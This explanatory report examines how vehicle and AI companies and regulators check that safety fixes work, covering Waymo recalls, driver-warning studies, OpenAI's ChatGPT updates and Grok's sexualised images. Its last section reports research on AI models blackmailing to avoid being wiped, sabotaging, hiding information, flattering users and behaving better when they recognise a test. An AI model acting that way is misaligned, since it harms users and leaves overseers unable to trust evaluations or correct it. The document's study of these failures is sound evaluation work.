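In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck minutes apart. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards at an angle, so it stuck out into the next lane, and Waymo's software may have predicted the pickup's movement wrongly. Two cars making the same mistake in the same scene suggests a repeatable fault, which is much easier to test than an occasional one. Waymo began installing a fix nine days later. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) says the company "developed and evaluated" the update but gives no results.

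The next recall, of 672 vehicles, followed a low-speed collision with a utility pole in a Phoenix alley in May 2024. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that all had to hold:

- The pole stood within the road's boundaries, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The software gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
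- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would avoid.

Waymo updated both the software and the map. Adding the missing edges to the map removes the first condition, and the company can verify that by inspecting the map, without any driving. The software change is harder to verify because the new version might score one pole correctly and a similar one wrongly. Waymo called this update "fully-validated" but did not describe the validation.

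The third recall, in May 2025, covered 1,212 vehicles and 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers over about two years. Nobody was hurt. This time there was no single fault, as some collisions came from how the software detected the barrier and others from how it responded. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) says the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions. Waymo gave no test results or collision rates to support this claim about frequency.

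Waymo probably had road data that could have helped. The last of the 16 collisions happened during the rollout, and the company did not say which version that car was running. By the time it filed the recall, its whole fleet had been running the update for four and a half months. At the earlier average rate, about three collisions would have happened in that time. If the update had made no difference, the chance of having none would have been about 5%, or lower if the fleet was growing. Waymo could have reported how many there were.

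NHTSA began investigating Waymo in May 2024, and the case eventually covered 367 reports, including 109 crashes and one injury, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*. In *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024), NHTSA asked for every relevant test and simulation, with the criteria and findings, and for miles and incidents by month in each area. With this information, it could have compared Waymo's tests with what happened on the road. NHTSA closed the case in July 2025, citing the pole and gate recalls and its analysis of the available data (Shepardson, 2025, *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior*). The test results and monthly rates do not appear to be public.

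The investigation also covered cars driving into construction zones, which neither recall addressed. Less than a year later, Waymo had to recall its cars over a fault involving freeway construction zones, though this may have had a different cause.

NHTSA had road data on hard braking. In August 2024 it closed a case about Cruise partly because the company's data showed fewer hard-braking incidents after its updates. NHTSA had analysed 7,632 such events, so a large change would have been easy to detect. In March 2025 it closed the Zoox braking case partly because of similar data. It published no before-and-after rates for either company. Cruise also made some of its updates while its operations were paused (Cruise, 2024), so the driving before and after the pause may not have been comparable.

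### Fixes that depend on drivers

A maker has to test a new warning on drivers for long enough to see whether those who respond well at first later learn to get around it.

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, studied 14 people who had never used a system like Autopilot. Each drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month while cameras recorded their hands and eyes. If Autopilot did not detect hands on the wheel, it displayed a reminder. If the driver didn't respond, it added sounds, then slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. The drivers received 3,858 reminders in 12,161 miles on Autopilot.

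| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that went no further, per 1,000 Autopilot miles | 262 | 331 |
| Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 Autopilot miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |

In the seconds around the basic reminders, the share of time drivers had no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first week and the fourth. Drivers also spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things. They had learned how long they could do this before the warnings became unpleasant, and in 126 cases they stopped the warning by nudging the wheel with a knee or another part of the body. Someone who looked only at escalations and lockouts would miss this and conclude that the warnings were making drivers more attentive.

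Mueller and colleagues also concluded that if drivers can learn a system's limits this well, stricter limits could teach them safer habits. The study was small, and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. It also used versions of Autopilot from before the 2023 recall, so it did not test the recall remedy. It still shows that a trial lasting an afternoon, or even a week, could make a new warning look better than it is.

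Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, came closer to testing an update. They lent Volvos to 29 people for four weeks each, and Volvo dealers installed two software updates during the study. The second gave the reminders more urgent colours and sounds. In their first two weeks, the nine people who drove after that update did things like eating or handling a phone for 32% of the time that the driver-assistance system was on, compared with 7% for the ten who drove between the two updates.

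The stronger warnings may not be why the later group was four times as distracted, because the researchers had also started recruiting people who drove more on highways and had changed the training to emphasise the system's benefits. When driving without assistance, the two groups were about equally distracted, at 15% and 13%, so the later group was probably not more careless in general. But the new training could have made them trust the system more. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) quotes Reagan as saying the team "couldn't say for sure" that the differences came from the software.

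Drivers in a much larger sample behaved better. In NHTSA's *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, 120 people drove 70,384 miles with both steering and speed assistance on. They were receptive to requests to take over, and using the system did not make them distracted more often. However, drivers who respond to warnings may still not watch the road between warnings.

A better test of a new warning would randomly assign drivers to the old or new version and follow them for at least a month. It would measure how long drivers look away and how fast they react to hazards, rather than how well they obey the warning.

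Robotaxis that ask remote workers for help need a similar test. Testing Waymo's software with correct answers from remote workers would not have revealed the problem on East Oltorf Street.

### Retests by outsiders

Independent retests of remedied cars are rare but have been useful. NHTSA tested Tesla's Autopilot remedy and inspected repaired rear axles, and both times it found reasons for doubt that would not have shown up in completion figures.

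No outside retest of the Cruise, Waymo or Zoox fixes appears to be public. Anyone can buy a Tesla and test it, but these companies own their whole fleets, so an outsider would need their cooperation or a regulator's help. IIHS already tests driver-assistance systems, and its *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* reports that many lacked reminders that were prompt and forceful enough. Those ratings compare different systems, but repeating the same tests on one car before and after an update would be a good check on its maker's claims.

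### What tests can establish

Tests can establish that updated cars behave differently in the situations tested. They can't show that every car has the update, which is a matter for the company's software records. To predict how often the cars will fail on the road, the company also has to know how often they meet each situation. The expected number of failures is the number of encounters multiplied by the chance of failing in each, added up over all situations. The figures below are invented:

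| Situation | Encounters per million miles | Old software fails | New software fails | Old failures per million miles | New failures per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car creeps out of a driveway and stops | 10 | 40% | 0% | 4 | 0 |
| A car pulls out without stopping | 200 | 1% | 1% | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | | | 6 | 2 |

The predicted fall is two-thirds. Tests can supply the failure percentages, but the number of encounters must come from driving records, and the total leaves out every situation the engineers failed to imagine. Cruise had both simulations and driving records, and the top of its estimated range was still ten times the bottom. Predicting injuries is even harder, because the company must also know how badly each kind of failure hurts people and whether the fix creates new dangers, such as rear-end collisions.

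Test evidence can be nearly enough when a fault is deterministic, meaning the same conditions produce it every time. The old software should fail whenever those conditions hold, and the new software should pass across their whole range and also pass the regression suite. The fix also shouldn't depend on how a person responds. Waymo's map correction for utility poles comes close to this standard. Zoox's fix for people lying beside a stopped car might too, if the software lost track of them at the same spots every time.

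The diagnosis must also account for all the known incidents. Waymo linked only some of its known school-bus violations to the fault its software fix was meant to correct. The fix may well have passed every test of that fault, but those tests could not show what had caused the other violations.

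## How have AI companies checked fixes to chatbots and other models?

OpenAI has checked its fixes to ChatGPT mainly by grading the chatbot's replies in tests and real conversations. After xAI restricted sexualised images from its chatbot Grok, outsiders made the most useful measurements. They found far fewer such images on the social network X but could still get Grok to make them. None of these measurements shows whether fewer people came to harm.

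A fix is easier to install in a chatbot than in a car, because the model usually runs on the company's own computers. But a company may offer the same model through several apps and websites, and a fix may cover only some of them.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version was more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

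OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its offline evaluations, which are sets of test questions put to a model, "generally looked good". It also ran an A/B test, in which a company gives a new version to some users and compares their reactions with those of users who have the old one. The small number of people who tried the update seemed to like it. The A/B test had a comparison group, which most of the vehicle recalls lacked.

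The A/B test measured roughly what the update had trained the model to produce. One change trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI's A/B tests rely partly on the same kind of ratings, so a model that has learned to please users will do well in those tests.

None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released the update because users had reacted well, and later described this as "the wrong call". OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial may together have weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Waymo's account of its school-bus fault was similar.

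The update reached all users on April 25. Two days later, to reduce the damage quickly, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation. On April 28 it started returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's account contains no before-and-after measurement of either step. OpenAI reports that GPT-4o traffic was back on the earlier version, and describes that version's replies as more balanced. For a rollback, confirming that the old version is running is nearly enough, because OpenAI had already used that version and knew much more about its behaviour than it could know about a new repair. The rollback also removed the extra flattery if the update had caused it.

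The rollback also restored whatever sycophancy the earlier version had, which may not have been trivial, since OpenAI had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. The change to the system prompt is harder to judge because it was in place for only about a day before the rollback replaced the model, and OpenAI published no figures on its effect. Outsiders could not easily measure the effect themselves, because the withdrawn version was no longer available in ChatGPT to compare with the old one.

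OpenAI also did not estimate how many people had followed bad advice. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a rare bad outcome could have affected many people in a few days. The company promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to block a release over bad behaviour even if the A/B test results look good.

### Replies to people in distress

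On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better when users showed signs of psychosis or mania, talked about suicide or self-harm, or seemed emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The company also expanded access to crisis hotlines, began sending some sensitive conversations to safer models, and added reminders to take breaks.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports how far undesired replies fell by three different methods:

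| Kind of conversation | Automated test | Real conversations | Clinicians' grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 94% | about 80% | 42% |
| Compared with | GPT-5 from August 2025 | GPT-5 from August 2025 | GPT-4o |

(The first column follows from the share of replies that passed. On psychosis and mania, for example, that share rose from 27% to 92%, so failures fell from 73% to 8%.)

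The automated tests used more than 1,000 difficult conversations of each kind. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), language models graded the replies, and the company had built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. Such tests can show whether the update corrected known failures, but they exaggerate the improvement in ordinary use because they leave out most of the conversations that were already going well. They can also miss new kinds of failure that the update introduced. OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent normal traffic.

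OpenAI also used the same written descriptions of good and bad replies both to train the model and to score it. If a description is wrong about what helps a person with delusions, the model could score better while giving worse help. OpenAI had outside mental-health experts review its definitions, which reduces this risk.

**Real conversations** are the best of the three sources for finding out whether bad replies became less common in use, but the relevant ones are hard to find among an enormous number of ordinary messages. OpenAI estimates that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a week have a conversation that explicitly indicates possible suicidal planning or intent. With 500 million weekly users, that 0.15% would be 750,000 people, which gives OpenAI far more cases to work with than Austin's 24 school-bus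 violations.

OpenAI acknowledges that its detection system has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases. These false alarms can make an update look less effective than it is. Suppose 1,000 messages in 10 million show real signs of psychosis, and the system catches 900 of them but wrongly flags 5,000 others. An update reduces bad replies to the 900 real cases from 20% to 7%, a fall of 65%. Among the false alarms, 1% of replies are bad both before and after. Total bad replies to flagged messages then fall from 230 to 113, or by only 51%.

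Missed cases can have the opposite effect. If the detection system and the chatbot overlook the same subtle signs of distress, the company will measure the improvement only in conversations where distress is easy to recognise.

OpenAI published the percentage by which bad replies fell, but not how common they were before. A 65% fall could be a drop from 20% to 7%, or from 1% to 0.35%. For suicide and self-harm, OpenAI attributed the fall to the new model and "additional safeguards" together, so the figure doesn't show how much the model alone contributed. It also did not mention a comparison group.

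The clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 replies and compared the updated model with GPT-4o, which is older than the model the October update replaced. Some of the improvement they saw may therefore have come with the first version of GPT-5. Pairs of clinicians agreed on whether a reply was acceptable between 71% and 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if each had picked at random with equal odds.

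Disagreement on that scale can make an improvement look much smaller. Suppose the true share of bad replies falls from 30% to 10%, a drop of two-thirds, but each clinician misjudges 15% of replies at random. Two clinicians would agree on about 75% of replies, and they would report a fall from 36% to 22%, a drop of only 39%. Real disagreements are not purely random, since clinicians may have different views about good care. But the example shows that the clinicians' 39% and the 65% from real conversations could both describe the same update.

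OpenAI also looked for regressions. Scores on most of its other safety tests rose, including those for sexual content and harassment, while the score for extremist content fell from 93.3% to 92.5%. On a test of about 4,000 factual questions, accuracy fell from 46% to 44% and the rate of made-up answers rose from 49% to 52%. These are minor setbacks if the model now responds better to suicidal users, but readers would not have learned of them if OpenAI had reported only on the three targeted areas.

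There is strong evidence that the updated model behaves differently in tests. OpenAI also has fairly good evidence that bad replies became less common in use, but it depends on private conversations that outsiders can't examine. An outside laboratory could check the model's test behavior by putting its own prompts to ChatGPT and having clinicians grade the replies, but that wouldn't show whether bad replies became less common in use.

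The clinicians graded text and did not follow patients, so they did not measure harm. A better reply may persuade someone to call a crisis line, or the person may close the app and do nothing. To measure harm, researchers would have to follow volunteers and compare those who used the old model with those who used the new one.

In May 2026 OpenAI described a newer safeguard that uses "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time. In internal testing, OpenAI found that everyday replies with and without the summaries were broadly comparable, and that users had no meaningful preference between them. This is a sensible check that the safeguard doesn't spoil ordinary conversations. But user preference alone is weak evidence that nothing else went wrong, because it had also made the sycophantic update look safe.

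### Grok's sexualised images of real people

In December 2025 and January 2026, users of X asked Grok to undress people in photographs, and the chatbot's account posted the results publicly. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, collected 20,000 images that the account made between December 25 and January 1. Its *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that 53% of the images show people in minimal attire, most of them women. Simple requests worked, so users did not have to trick the software.

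The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, also sampled 20,000 images and classed 65% as sexualised. The Decoder reported that the group used this sample to estimate a total of about three million sexualised images. The sample included 101 sexualised images of people who were probably children, which implies about 23,000 overall. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives that number as a minimum, but it is an estimate, and sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

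On January 9 the company limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, although Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that the separate Grok app still made images for free. On January 14 X announced restrictions to stop Grok from undressing real people in images, according to Kapoor's *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (2026). X said it had "implemented technological measures", which is a claim about what it had installed.

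Several outsiders then checked the fix. Nine Reuters reporters in Britain and the United States uploaded photographs of themselves and each other, all clothed, and asked Grok to put the people in sexualised or humiliating poses. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* describes their results. Desmarais (2026) reports a test by Euronews and an analysis by AI Forensics in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*.

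| Tester | Date in January 2026 | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 13–14 | Images posted by Grok's account on X | Under 10% showed minimal attire, down from about half |
| Reuters | 14–16 | 55 requests by reporters | 45 sexualised images |
| AI Forensics | 19–20 | 2,000 users' conversations with Grok | Most of the content showed nudity or sexual activity |
| Euronews | 20 | Its own request for a sexual image | Grok refused |
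| Reuters | 27–28 | 43 requests by reporters | 29 sexualised images |

The first row is the best evidence that anything improved, because an independent group measured the same account's real output before and after. But the improvement had already happened by January 13 or 14, so the measures announced on the 14th may not have caused it. X might have introduced them a few days early, or the subscription rule might have caused the improvement. Verified users made 22% of the images before that rule and nearly all of them afterwards, so the two samples come from largely different groups of users.

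The Reuters test shows that the fix was incomplete. In 31 of the first 45 successful requests, the reporters had told Grok that the person in the photograph was especially vulnerable. But the reporters began on the day of the announcement and had no earlier results, so their test can't show how much the restrictions helped. The later drop from 82% to 67% isn't good evidence of further progress either. A gap that large would appear about one time in ten even if Grok had not changed. Reuters could not tell whether a model change, a policy change or randomness caused the drop.

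The reporters also sent the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined. This comparison shows that refusing such requests was technically possible, but it can't isolate the effect of Grok's fix.

Refusals are hard to count, too. Across both batches, 24 requests did not produce a sexualised image of the person, but Grok called the request inappropriate in only seven cases. In others, it gave no answer, showed a generic error or drew somebody else. A tester who counts all 24 as refusals may mistake technical failures for a working safeguard.

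### How can the results differ if nobody is wrong?

AI Forensics found sexualised content in under 10% of the images Grok posted on X, while Reuters got it from 82% of its requests for sexualised images. The AI Forensics percentage is a share of all images, including harmless ones, so it falls if users mostly stop asking for sexualised images, even if Grok still grants most of the requests it gets.

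A fix can also restrict one route to a model and leave another open. WIRED's *Elon Musk's Grok 'Undressing' Problem Isn't Fixed* quotes Paul Bouchaud, the lead researcher at AI Forensics, as saying that his team could generate nudity on Grok's website in ways that "Grok on X cannot". LBC reported that Guardian reporters got similar results from Grok Imagine, Grok's tool for making pictures and video. When they asked it to put clothed women in bikinis, it made short videos of the women undressing. X could accurately say that it had restricted the Grok account on X while Grok's website still produced worse images.

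**Region and account type** can also change the test result. X had announced extra restrictions in places where such images are illegal, but didn't name the places, so a filter might block a tester in one country and not in another. WIRED partly addressed this by using free accounts in both Britain and the United States, and was able to make the images in both. Other users told WIRED that they could no longer make the images they had made before.

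Even two identical requests from one account may not reach the same **version**. ChatGPT can switch to a different model for a single sensitive message and then switch back, according to a statement by its head, Nick Turley, quoted by Willison (2025). Someone who tests how ChatGPT responds to a suicidal user may therefore be testing two models in one conversation. Chance also plays a part. If Grok was refusing between a fifth and a third of requests, as in the Reuters test, Euronews could easily have received a refusal on its first try. (Grok also told Euronews that xAI had blocked such images. A chatbot's description of its own restrictions is poor evidence about them.)

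The choice of prompts can produce the largest gap between a company's results and an outsider's. Suppose an image generator used to grant every request to undress someone. After a fix, it refuses 98% of plainly worded requests but only 20% of disguised ones. If 95% of users word their requests plainly, the company will correctly report that successful requests fell by 94%, while an outsider who tries only disguised requests will find that 80% of them still work.

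The company's figure may not last, because users can learn to disguise their requests. If half of the users start doing so, 41% of all requests will succeed, even though the software hasn't changed. People who want these images search for wording that works, whereas school bus drivers don't search for situations in which a driverless car fails to detect the bus. A measurement from the first week after a fix to a chatbot can therefore go out of date much faster than one for a car.

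This doesn't excuse the Reuters results, since the reporters didn't disguise their requests and often told Grok that the person had not agreed. A company can't reasonably blame the tester's choice of prompts when a plain request still works most of the time.

### What regulators did about Grok

Malaysia and the Philippines relied on the announcement alone and lifted their blocks on Grok soon after it. On January 15 Britain's online-safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), called the measures "a welcome development" but kept its investigation open. The next day California's attorney general sent a cease-and-desist letter ordering X and Grok to stop generating explicit images of people without their consent.

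On January 26, the European Commission opened its own investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). A Commission official told reporters that X's measures had not convinced the Commission (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images*). Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. The Commission therefore can't compare the results of the fix with an earlier published estimate of the risk. NHTSA hoped to make a similar comparison when it asked Tesla what reduction in crashes the company had predicted.

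Ofcom planned the most direct check, which was to test X and Grok with its own accounts and devices in February and March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Controlling the accounts removes much of the uncertainty about region and account type. But Ofcom had determined that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case, so its investigation covers Grok on X and excludes the separate Grok website, where outside testers got the most explicit results.

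During the investigation, Ofcom also found that, under certain conditions, users who had not proved they were adults could still see pornography on X. X changed its systems immediately after Ofcom raised this. On October 14, Ofcom cited the change when it announced that it would stop assessing X's duties to protect children from harmful content and concentrate on illegal content (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). It made no finding on those duties and did not publish a test of the new age checks, though it would keep monitoring them, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

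As of early December 2026, Ofcom still lists the case as open, and Vergnolle describes the Commission's investigation as undecided. A European ban on AI tools that digitally undress people took effect that week.

In the United States, Oregon and Virginia sued Musk's companies on November 23. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026) accuses them of promoting X and Grok as safe while failing to prevent sexualized images. Rankin's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (2026) reports that SpaceXSI, the AI subsidiary of Musk's SpaceX, replied that it had acted promptly to tighten protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. That reply concerns how fast the company acted, and the courts may also want to know how well the protections worked.

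Companies may also have to decide what to count. A sexualised picture of a real person can hurt that person as soon as others see it, so counting Grok's images comes closer to measuring harm than counting ChatGPT's bad replies does. But one person may appear in hundreds of images, and old images can keep doing damage after a fix has stopped new ones. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that such material was still on the service months after the company's pledge.

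## Why can a model pass the test for a fix and still misbehave?

A model can pass the test for a fix because its training covered situations like those in the test and barely changed its behaviour in others, or because it recognised the test and behaved better than usual. It can also pass by luck. Even a model that has improved may have a new fault that nobody tested for, or may lose the improvement in a later update.

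### Training that covers only the tested cases

In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that AI models from across the industry sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model handles a company's email, which shows that the model is about to be wiped and that the employee responsible is having an affair. Some models tried to blackmail him.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of training this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4 in *Teaching Claude Why*. They scored each version on three tests that gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Before the extra training, the model misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

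The obvious repair was to train the model on cases like the tests. The team generated thousands of similar dilemmas and kept only the transcripts in which the model resisted the temptation. Every example showed the right behaviour, but misbehaviour fell only to 15%. Examples in which the model also explained its ethical reasons worked much better:

| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
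|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with the right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More dilemmas of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

(A token is a word or part of a word.)

In the advice examples, the user faces the dilemma and the model only discusses it, whereas in the tests the model acts on its own with software tools. Because the two are so different, the advice-trained model's low score is better evidence of a general change. Scores on the three tests did not distinguish this model from the one trained on 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, but the advice-trained model did best on a separate automated audit of many kinds of misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that training on test-like cases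 is risky because it can make misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

Something similar happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model. Anthropic trained it on dilemmas similar to the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on those dilemmas.

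Direct training may be enough to fix a narrow fault, such as a weakness to one trick for getting round a model's safeguards. But it is hard to know whether a fault is narrow, as it was with Waymo's school-bus fix. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training, which teaches a model how it should behave, "often generalizes poorly". Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

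Some fixes do work beyond the tests used to develop them. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents that looked for fixes to ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy. The best fixes also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents had to improve several test scores at once, which may have ruled out fixes that suited only one test.

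To find out whether a fix works beyond its training examples, testers need held-out cases that differ from those examples in several ways. They can reword the request, translate it, spread it over a long conversation, or give the model tools. Even small changes can affect behavior. In a research-sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Anthropic now thinks the original fault arose largely because nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was chat without tools, so a test that used only chat would probably have missed it.

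Held-out tests also become less reliable with repeated use. If engineers try twenty fixes and release the one with the best score, they have used the test to make the fix. Publishing a test can also make it less reliable, because later models may train on descriptions of it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes an experiment in which training models on documents about test design raised their safety scores, although the models never mentioned being in a test.

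### Models that recognise tests

A fix can look better than it is if the model recognises when it is being tested and behaves well then, but worse with real users. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have had this problem as well as narrow training. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the researcher Neel Nanda said the model scored 0% on Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour but realised when it was being tested.

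In 2025 Schoen and colleagues, at OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, trained models not to take covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from users. Covert actions became rarer in tests, but the models also mentioned tests more often in their written reasoning. When the researchers changed that reasoning, they found that thinking about a test made covert actions less likely. Some of the measured improvement may therefore have come from the models' awareness of being tested, as Heidari and colleagues note. Mentions of tests also rose sharply after training that was meant only to make a model more capable, so the fix was not the only possible source of that awareness.

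Researchers measure a model's awareness of being tested in two main ways. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, distinguishes unprompted awareness, when a model mentions a test without being asked, from prompted awareness, when it can identify a test when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) measures prompted awareness, partly because a model may not write down everything that affects its answer.

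OpenAI's researchers compared ordinary tests with real ChatGPT conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used GPT-5.2 both to produce the replies and, in separate runs, to judge whether each transcript came from a test:

| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| The detector classed the transcript as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
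| The model's reasoning said it was in an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| The model reasoned about how people were overseeing it | 0.84–76% | 0.12% |

The detector mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Removing those clues may not be enough for dangerous tasks. The British institute points out that companies probably don't yet use models in many of the situations it tests, so a model could reasonably classify such a situation as a possible test, however realistic the details.

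A model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari and colleagues searched the internal activity of six openly available models for a pattern that separated test prompts from ordinary ones. Given one prompt of each kind, the best measurement in each model correctly picked out the test more than 70% of the time. But at least 93.9% of each model's replies showed no sign that it was aware of being tested, according to another AI model that graded them. The internal measurement was also almost useless for predicting which replies would mention a test.

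The results depended heavily on the grading scale. On a scale from 0 to 3, the grader found some sign of awareness of being tested in roughly 3–6% of replies from the fully trained Olmo 3 models, but on a scale from 0 to 100, it scored more than half of them above zero. A company that reports how often its model mentions tests therefore has to use the same grader and scale before and after a fix. Even then, the figure is weak evidence of how often the model is aware of a test without mentioning it.

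### How much of an improvement comes from awareness?

Suppose a company trains a chatbot to stop deceiving users, and the training also makes it better at recognising tests. The figures below are invented:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of test cases it recognises | 10% | 60% |
| Deceives when it recognises the test | 5% | 3% |
| Deceives when it does not | 20% | 12% |
| Overall deception in the test | 18.5% | 6.6% |

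Deception in the test falls by 64%, from 18.5% to 6.6%. With real users, whose conversations hardly ever look like tests, it falls by 40%, from about 20% to 12%. To separate better behaviour from greater awareness of being tested, an analyst can work out that the new model would have scored 11.1% (0.1 × 3% + 0.9 × 12%) if it had recognised only 10% of the cases as tests. The fall from 18.5% to 11.1% is due to better behaviour, and the remaining fall to 6.6% is due to greater awareness.

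Filling in the table is harder than doing the calculation. If the analyst sorts replies by whether the model mentioned a test, replies where it was aware of the test but didn't mention it end up in the wrong row. The cases where the model mentions a test may also be the most artificial, and may differ in other ways that affect its behaviour. Researchers therefore try to change the model's awareness while keeping the task the same.

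A model can pass a test because it recognises that it is being tested and behaves better than it otherwise would. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports experiments on whether models' own values bias their answers. Telling the models that the prompt was designed to test their behaviour greatly reduced the bias in almost all of them, even though most had shown few clear signs of recognising a test without being told. The experiment doesn't show how much awareness hides the bias in a typical test, where any hints are much weaker.

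Researchers can also edit the model's reasoning, adding or removing a remark about being tested, and then let it continue. The results so far conflict. Heidari and colleagues cite one team that found little effect on the behaviour of openly available reasoning models, and another that found awareness made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests in a safety test. These edits can't remove awareness that never appears in the reasoning.

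Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can strengthen or weaken the pattern linked to awareness of being tested. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results from doing this to a 49-billion-parameter Llama Nemotron model. Weakening the pattern left the model's self-preservation score almost unchanged, while strengthening it lowered the score from 56.7% to 39.9%. Only 0.8% of replies in the original test contained words suggesting awareness, so there may have been little to weaken. This gives some reassurance that awareness did not distort the original score much. But an update that happened to make this model better at recognising tests could lower its score by many points without changing how it behaved with users.

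Changing a model's internal activity may affect more than its awareness of being tested, so researchers need to try the method on a model when they already know how it behaves with real users. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Hua and colleagues, who deliberately trained a model to behave differently in tests. Adjusting its internal activity made it behave in a test as it did with real users. This is good evidence that the method can work, at least on a model built to have the problem. Outside testers usually can't use the method on commercial models because they have no access to the models' internal activity.

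If none of these methods is available, evaluators may have to report that they can't reach a conclusion. One outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

### Tests built from real conversations

Testers can avoid many of the clues by using conversations that real people have already had. Williams and colleagues did this with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases:

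1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Count how often each kind of misbehaviour appears, and look for kinds that nobody has seen before.
4. After release, make the same count in real conversations and compare it with the prediction.

The detector's results for these simulated conversations were close to those for real ones. The method also correctly predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common after release 92% of the time, counting only misbehaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A set of prompts chosen because earlier models had handled them badly was right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. (The 92% covers only the kinds of misbehaviour for which both methods gave a prediction. Across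 all kinds it was 84%.) OpenAI used similarly difficult prompts to report large improvements in ChatGPT's replies to people in distress.

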